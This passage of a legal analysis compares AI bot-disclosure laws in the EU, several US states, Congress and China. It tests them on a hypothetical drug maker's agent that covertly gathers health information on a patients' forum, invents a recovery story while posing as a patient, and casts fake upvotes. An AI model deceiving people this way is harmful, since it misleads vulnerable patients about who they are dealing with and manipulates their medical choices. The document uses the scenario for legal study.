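The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied first that AI has no free speech rights. It quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who compares AI to a toaster but accepts that restricting AI speech can violate the rights of humans. It also relied on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. She suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices. The operator of a large language model often can't predict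 its next sentence, unlike a programmer who writes a chatbot's answers in advance.

This reply is weaker than it looks because AB 410 put its duty on the person using the bot, and that person has rights. A drug maker that tells an agent to praise its tablet has chosen the message, even if it doesn't choose each word. The committee also quoted Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who write that AI programs have no self to express. But their article concludes that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output, largely because people have a right to use AI to speak and to hear what it produces. The committee conceded that some bots follow a human's message so closely that the law might restrict that human's speech.

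Its second reply is better. Disclosure rules restrict speech less than bans do, and a federal appeals court has observed that judges review disclosure rules less strictly and routinely uphold them. AB 410 would have treated all opinions alike, since a bot could discuss anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot. But a different appeals court reaffirmed in 2024 that compelled speech can be as serious as compelled silence, so a court might not have upheld the bill.

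A duty to disclose only that an account is automated does little damage to anonymity, since the operator can remain unnamed. The threat to anonymity comes from enforcement. The 2018 proposal to make platforms act quickly on reports would have encouraged them to challenge real people, and innocent members can already lose their accounts through such challenges. A law that prosecutors enforce against operators after an investigation carries less of that risk, though it will also catch fewer bots.

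The EU's demand that agents name the person they act for would meet more resistance in the United States. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Someone who uses an agent to criticise her local government could cite that case. A company selling tablets has a weaker claim to anonymity, because American courts are more willing to make sellers add accurate factual statements to their advertising. A sensible American law would therefore require every autonomous agent to disclose that it is an AI, but require the operator's name only when the agent serves a commercial interest.

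### Other states, Congress and China

Under Utah's law, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction generally has to disclose it only if the consumer clearly asks whether she is dealing with a human. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose without being asked in some high-risk interactions, for example when the AI collects health information and gives personal medical advice. The law protects businesses from penalties if their AI clearly identifies itself as AI from the start.

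Maine's 2025 law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in trade and commerce in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking the chatbot is human, unless they clearly notify the consumer that it is not. The law doesn't require proof that the business intended to deceive, which makes it easier to enforce than SB 1001. New Jersey's bot law is closer to SB 1001 because it targets operators who hide a bot's identity to make a sale.

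Companion chatbot laws address a different risk, that people may become attached to software or rely on it in a crisis. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers AI with humanlike responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", according to the law firm O'Melveny. The operator must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must remind users it knows to be minors every three hours, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Washington has a similar law. These laws protect people who open a companion app but would rarely help someone who meets an agent in a shared forum.

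No general federal law requires bots to identify themselves. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission applied existing restrictions on robocalls to AI-generated voices, after calls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote. In Congress, the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require AI chatbots to disclose at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes afterward that they are not human. The bill mainly aims to protect children, and like the AI companion laws, it suits a private chat better than a group thread.

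China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to AI-generated content rather than to conversations. Companies that offer generative AI must put visible labels on some of its output and hidden labels in its files. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check for hidden labels and mark posts they suspect are AI-generated. The rules cover a lot that other laws miss, because they apply whether or not a post sells anything or gets a reply. But an AI company can supply text without a visible label to a customer who asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the label doesn't name an operator. China also makes many platforms verify their users' identities, so its government can find the person behind an account even when other members can't, which makes the unmasking that Lamo and Calo fear a much more serious problem there.

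| Law | Trigger | Who has the duty | What they disclose | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with a person | Provider | Nature, and under the guidelines also the agent's operator | Obvious AI, authorised crime investigation, purely scientific research | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 1001 | Deception by a bot to promote a sale or influence an election | Person using the bot | Nature | Platforms' service providers | None of its own |
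| California, AB 410 (not enacted) | First communication, and any question about identity | Person using the bot | Nature | Human oversight, bots nobody would take for human, stricter laws | $1,000 per violation |
| Utah | A clear question during a consumer transaction, or some high-risk professional services | Business or licensed professional | Nature | Protection for AI that identifies itself throughout | Up to $2,500 per violation |
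| Maine | Commercial chatbot that could pass for human | Person using the chatbot | Nature | Chatbots that would mislead no reasonable consumer | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbot that could pass for human, with reminders for minors | Operator of the chatbot | Nature | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
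| China, labelling rules | AI-generated content | AI company, person posting and platform | That the content is AI-generated | Unlabelled output on request, if the user accepts responsibility | Set by other laws |

### The patients' forum under five laws

Suppose the patients' forum has members in the EU, California, Utah and Maine, and the drug maker built its agent in-house. The company is then both the agent's provider and its user, so it can't shift the duty to disclose to someone else. The table shows whether each law would require the agent to disclose anything.

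| Stage | EU | SB 1001 | AB 410, if enacted | Utah | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every thread | No | No | No | No | No |
| Asks about nausea | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Only if asked, and perhaps not then | Doubtful |
| Poses as a recovered patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if asked | Probably |

No disclosure law applies to the first stage, reading, because all five depend on the agent communicating or interacting with someone. China's labelling rules wouldn't apply either, since the agent hasn't published anything. The company may owe members a notice under Article 14 of the GDPR, but that duty comes from data protection law and applies equally when a person collects the same data by hand.

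When the agent asks about nausea, Article 50(1) requires it to disclose that it is an AI and, under the guidelines, that it works for the drug maker. Because the subject is health and some members may be vulnerable, a single notice on its profile would be risky, and a label on every post would be safer. If the woman who halved her dose replies as if the agent were another patient, it must correct that impression. Article 50(1) doesn't require it to tell her that the company will record her answer and use it to sell more tablets.

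SB 1001 probably doesn't apply, because the question contains nothing false and doesn't encourage anyone to buy a tablet, even though the company hopes to sell more of them eventually. AB 410 would have required the agent to identify itself as a bot, but not to name the company. Utah's law would require disclosure only if a member clearly asked whether she was dealing with a human, and the company could still argue that a question about side effects isn't part of a consumer transaction. Maine's law has a similar difficulty, because collecting information from patients may not count as trade with them.

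**Posing as a patient.** The invented recovery meets every element of SB 1001, because the agent misleads Californians about its identity and the content of its message in order to keep them buying the tablet. The company's intent would be easy to prove from the agent's instructions but very hard to prove otherwise. Maine's law probably applies too, since a disguised testimonial is a form of advertising. In Utah, the company could tell the story to the whole forum without disclosing that the agent is an AI until somebody asked.

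A bot label would satisfy SB 1001 even if the bot's story were false. Other laws prohibit specific deceptions, whether a human or an AI writes the text. EU consumer law forbids traders to pose as consumers, and a 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule bans testimonials from people who don't exist.

Disclosure laws are less likely to cover the agent's upvotes. A vote carries no message that anyone can answer, so it probably isn't an interaction under the Commission's definition, and a click probably doesn't "communicate" in the sense of the American laws. Fake votes may still break consumer law or the forum's own rules.

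The company could also avoid most of these duties by hiring someone to review and edit the agent's drafts and post them from her own account. Under the EU guidelines she would be the main party to the conversation if her review was genuine. Her account wouldn't be a bot under SB 1001 if she was really responsible for its posts, and AB 410 covered only bots that communicated autonomously. The bans on fake testimonials would still apply to the recovery story. But if she asked about nausea under a neutral username and recorded the answers, no law on AI disclosure would make her reveal who was paying her.
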